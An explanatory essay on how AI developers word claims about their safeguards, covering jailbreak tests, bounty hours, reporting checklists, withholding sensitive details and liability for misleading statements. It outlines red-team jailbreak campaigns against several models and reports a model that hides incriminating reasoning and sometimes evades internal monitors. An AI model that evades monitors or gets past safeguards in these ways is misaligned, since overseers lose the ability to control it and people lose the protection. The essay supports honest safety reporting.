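Late changes to a standard cause suspicion even when they are justified. The blog post *Claude 4 You* criticizes Anthropic for loosening a security requirement nine days before activating its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The requirement no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had decided the old rule was mistaken or had been unable to meet it.

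### Common overclaims

No amount of testing could support the claim that a safeguard "cannot be jailbroken", because it covers every possible input. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic instead says it expects its cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Testers can refute that, but only if they know what counts as a break. The UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get a whole one. The safeguard fell well short of the claim if single answers count as a break, but if only whole tasks count, the attack was too short to test the claim.

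"No universal jailbreak found" is often true, but readers may take it to mean that none exists. A developer can support even the weaker claim that universal jailbreaks are rare or hard to find only with a search that would probably have found one. The Fable 5 launch post says that an outside bounty programme "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts in a public contest, which works out to 36 seconds per attempt. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful.

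The launch post said that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak and that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible. Even so, the blog post *Fable 5 Pwned* said that Anthropic had called the classifiers "bulletproof".

Hours of testing are informative only if the same testers would have broken a weaker safeguard. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team breaks 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If a bad system fails on one benchmark prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one half as often, a single campaign in which that team fails to break a system is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure. A team that breaks 90% of both kinds provides no evidence about which kind it faced when it fails to break one. Developers should therefore give the same attackers an easier target as a control. Anthropic did so with an automated attacker,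 which completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7.

A new attack can quickly defeat a safeguard that blocks a high share of known ones. An unnamed partner of Anthropic tried 30 public jailbreaks on the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the model complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests. The UK institute's new jailbreak got answers from the same version within hours. To claim protection from new attacks, a developer needs results on techniques that appeared after it finished building the safeguard.

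To support the claim "stronger than any earlier model", a developer needs to test every model with the same attackers, tasks and grader, and report an uncertainty interval for the difference. If it cites an official's praise, it needs the official's own account of what was tested, for how long and against what comparison. Anthropic reported that US government researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" but included no such account from them, so a customer cannot tell what standard the researchers used.

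Here are three of these claims rewritten for the example assistant, using invented results:

| Overclaim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "It cannot be jailbroken." | "None of 145 testers without weapons training got version 2.1 to answer 20 of our 25 chemical-weapons questions within 100 hours each. With 95% confidence, at most about 2% of similar people would succeed." |
| "It blocks 99.5% of jailbreaks." | "Version 2.1 blocked 1,990 of the 2,000 techniques we had collected by January 1. It blocked 150 of 200 that first appeared later, or 75% (95% interval: 68% to 81%)." |
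| "It is stronger than any earlier version." | "The same automated attacker completed 24 of 300 tasks against version 2.0 and 6 of 300 against version 2.1, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval: 3 to 9). We did not retest older versions." |

The second rewrite replaces 99.5% with 75%. The lower figure is more relevant to a customer who expects attackers to invent new methods, though this rewrite would probably worry a marketing department most.

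### What developers wrote in 2025 and 2026

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that the company's mitigations "curtail a majority of the risk". A majority could be 51% or 99%, and the tests counted refusals rather than measuring risk. The card describes the tests more precisely, saying that xAI wrote thousands of harmful requests in several languages, tried them with and without jailbreaks, and had another model grade the replies.

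A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) said the new model refused "almost all harmful requests" and reported the share it answered as 0.00. Because that figure is rounded to two decimal places, the true share could be anything below 0.5%, or up to 24 answers in 5,000 requests. Reporting the number of requests and the number answered would take no more space and would let readers calculate a confidence interval.

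Google DeepMind says on its public safety page, *Frontier Safety*, that its models undergo "rigorous evaluations" and meet "high standards". Both phrases are too vague to refute, but the page links to fuller documents, including the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is devoted to severe risks. A general summary does little harm if the detailed report supports it, but a customer who reads only the summary learns almost nothing.

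On September 1, 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) left out these useful figures and said only that Astra was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks". The share of requests that got through had fallen from 41% to 8.5%, a more impressive result than "significantly" conveys. A summary that included this result would still need to note that it describes the model's own refusals on OpenAI's tests, not the complete set of safeguards.

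The same overview follows good practice by including unfavorable results in its list of the most important things to know about the launch. OpenAI says there that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to. Companies often put such results near the end of a long document.

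Anthropic's Fable 5 card also includes a useful dated list of corrections. An entry from June 25 corrects the summary's rating of alignment risk (the risk from the model's own misbehaviour) from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. Without the list, a reader who noticed the change might have suspected that the company had quietly improved its own rating.

### A chemical jailbreak of a biological safeguard

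When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced new protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In a six-hour test, FAR.AI then found what *Claude 4 You* calls a simple universal jailbreak, and Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, also reported success. Both had asked about chemical weapons. Anthropic replied that both results were out of scope because its strongest protections covered only biological weapons at the time.

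The main text of Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the measures focus on "CBRN-weapons related tasks of concern". A footnote to that phrase, quoted in *Claude 4 You*, limits the measures initially to biological weapons, which Anthropic believed accounted for most of the risk. One reader wondered whether the company had added the footnote after the jailbreaks, but found it in the earliest archived copies.

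Anthropic was therefore right that the chemical jailbreaks did not refute its claim as written. But the footnote excluded three of the four kinds of weapon the sentence named, and the main text encouraged the broader reading by using sarin, a chemical weapon, as an example of information the measures did not aim to withhold. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the measures as suitable for a model that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team page later repeated the CBRN description.

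Anthropic's defence is further complicated because the public demonstration that supplied its main red-team evidence used only chemical-weapons questions. Those questions are a fair test of the classifier technique, but a company that uses them to show that the technique works should explain prominently why a chemical jailbreak of the product doesn't count. Anthropic could have prevented most of the dispute by writing "biological weapons" in the main sentence.

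Anthropic was clearer about Fable 5's cyber classifiers. The list it published after the model's suspension also included activities the classifiers do not cover, such as fraud without malware and cheating in games. Anthropic warned that the list might change.

### What persuades outsiders

Testers are more credible when they can publish results that the developer dislikes. The Fable 5 card quotes the UK institute's findings, including the partial jailbreak and a warning that the time it took does not show how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a less flattering result from the same institute, a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

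Outside reviewers also tend to word conclusions more narrowly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not secretly pursue their own aims. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. On one part of the case, they found "moderate confirmation" that current models do not reliably show the specific behaviours the tests measured. This conclusion is much weaker than "these models cannot scheme", and readers can see from it which new evidence would matter.

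Bounties are persuasive because they pay people to prove the developer wrong, but a bounty that seems hopeless may attract little effort. Anthropic found its private Fable 5 contest so difficult that it paid participants by the hour to continue, to keep them engaged. A developer that cites an unclaimed bounty should therefore report how many people tried and for how long.

Reporting standards help outsiders notice what a report leaves out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist, drawn up with advice from 23 experts, for reporting tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Its items include which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how the graders worked, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. They also include what evidence would falsify the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered those conditions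 in advance.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they considered, but none gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. Leaving out a detail can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models pick one correct answer. When the test's makers used the harder version they recommend, in which models must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

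STREAM's first version does not cover red-teaming, so a developer could follow it completely and still report safeguard tests poorly. It also assesses only how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a broader documentation scheme, adds checks that matter for safeguards, such as whether results stay the same when testers reword the prompts, repeat the test or change the grader.

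### What to withhold

Detailed reporting can help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, lists three kinds of material evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous information, attack methods that would help malicious people, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data.

A developer can state all eleven parts of a claim without publishing a working prompt. An attacker gains little from learning that 145 people worked for 100 hours each, and may be discouraged. But a very short time-to-break shows attackers that the safeguard is an easy target. A developer can reasonably delay publishing such a result until it has fixed the weakness, but not indefinitely. Listing exclusions also shows attackers where the safeguard does not apply. However, they could often discover this with a few easy tries, while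 customers who don't know about the gap may rely on protection that isn't there.

For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the full material to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the public report. A regulator could receive the prompts, transcripts and unfixed weaknesses in a confidential annex. The regulator should state publicly whether the annex supports the published claim, because confirming only that the annex exists would be of little use.

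### Liability for misleading claims

California's SB 53 makes some overclaims illegal. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, a developer of frontier models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

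A statement can mislead even if every word is true. Suppose the example assistant's developer advertises "14,500 hours of testing without a jailbreak", but nearly all the hours went into attacking an older model with different safeguards. Most readers would wrongly conclude that the current safeguards had been tested for that long. The developer would have a much stronger argument that it had acted reasonably if it stated which model the testers attacked.

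Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive claims about any product. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The commission does not have to prove intent, and good faith is no defence. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it says that tests prove the claim, it must have those tests. In 2025 the commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. The same reasoning would apply to a claim that a safeguard "blocks 99.5% of jailbreaks" if the developer had tested it only against old jailbreaks.

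### Is vagueness safer?

These rules give company lawyers another reason to advise against publishing numbers. The discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the worry that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This worry is partly justified, because American law generally tolerates vague boasts that no reasonable buyer would rely on. Claiming "high standards" therefore carries less legal risk than publishing a failure rate that turns out to be wrong.

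SB 53 limits how much a large developer can withhold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the developer must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of any outside evaluators, though it may do so in a system card. Outsiders can also test a public model without the developer's help. Timm and colleagues published their jailbreak results for four companies' models, regardless of what those companies had chosen to disclose. If a company publishes no results of its own, an outsider's may be the only ones available.

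These pressures are still too weak to make candour the obvious choice. A developer that reports 3 successful attacks in 145 attempts looks worse than a rival that promises "industry-leading protection", until a customer asks the rival for its own count. Regulators could strengthen these pressures by requiring every large developer to include the same parts in its claims, and by treating a prompt public correction as evidence of good faith. Large customers could put the same requirement in their contracts without waiting for a law.
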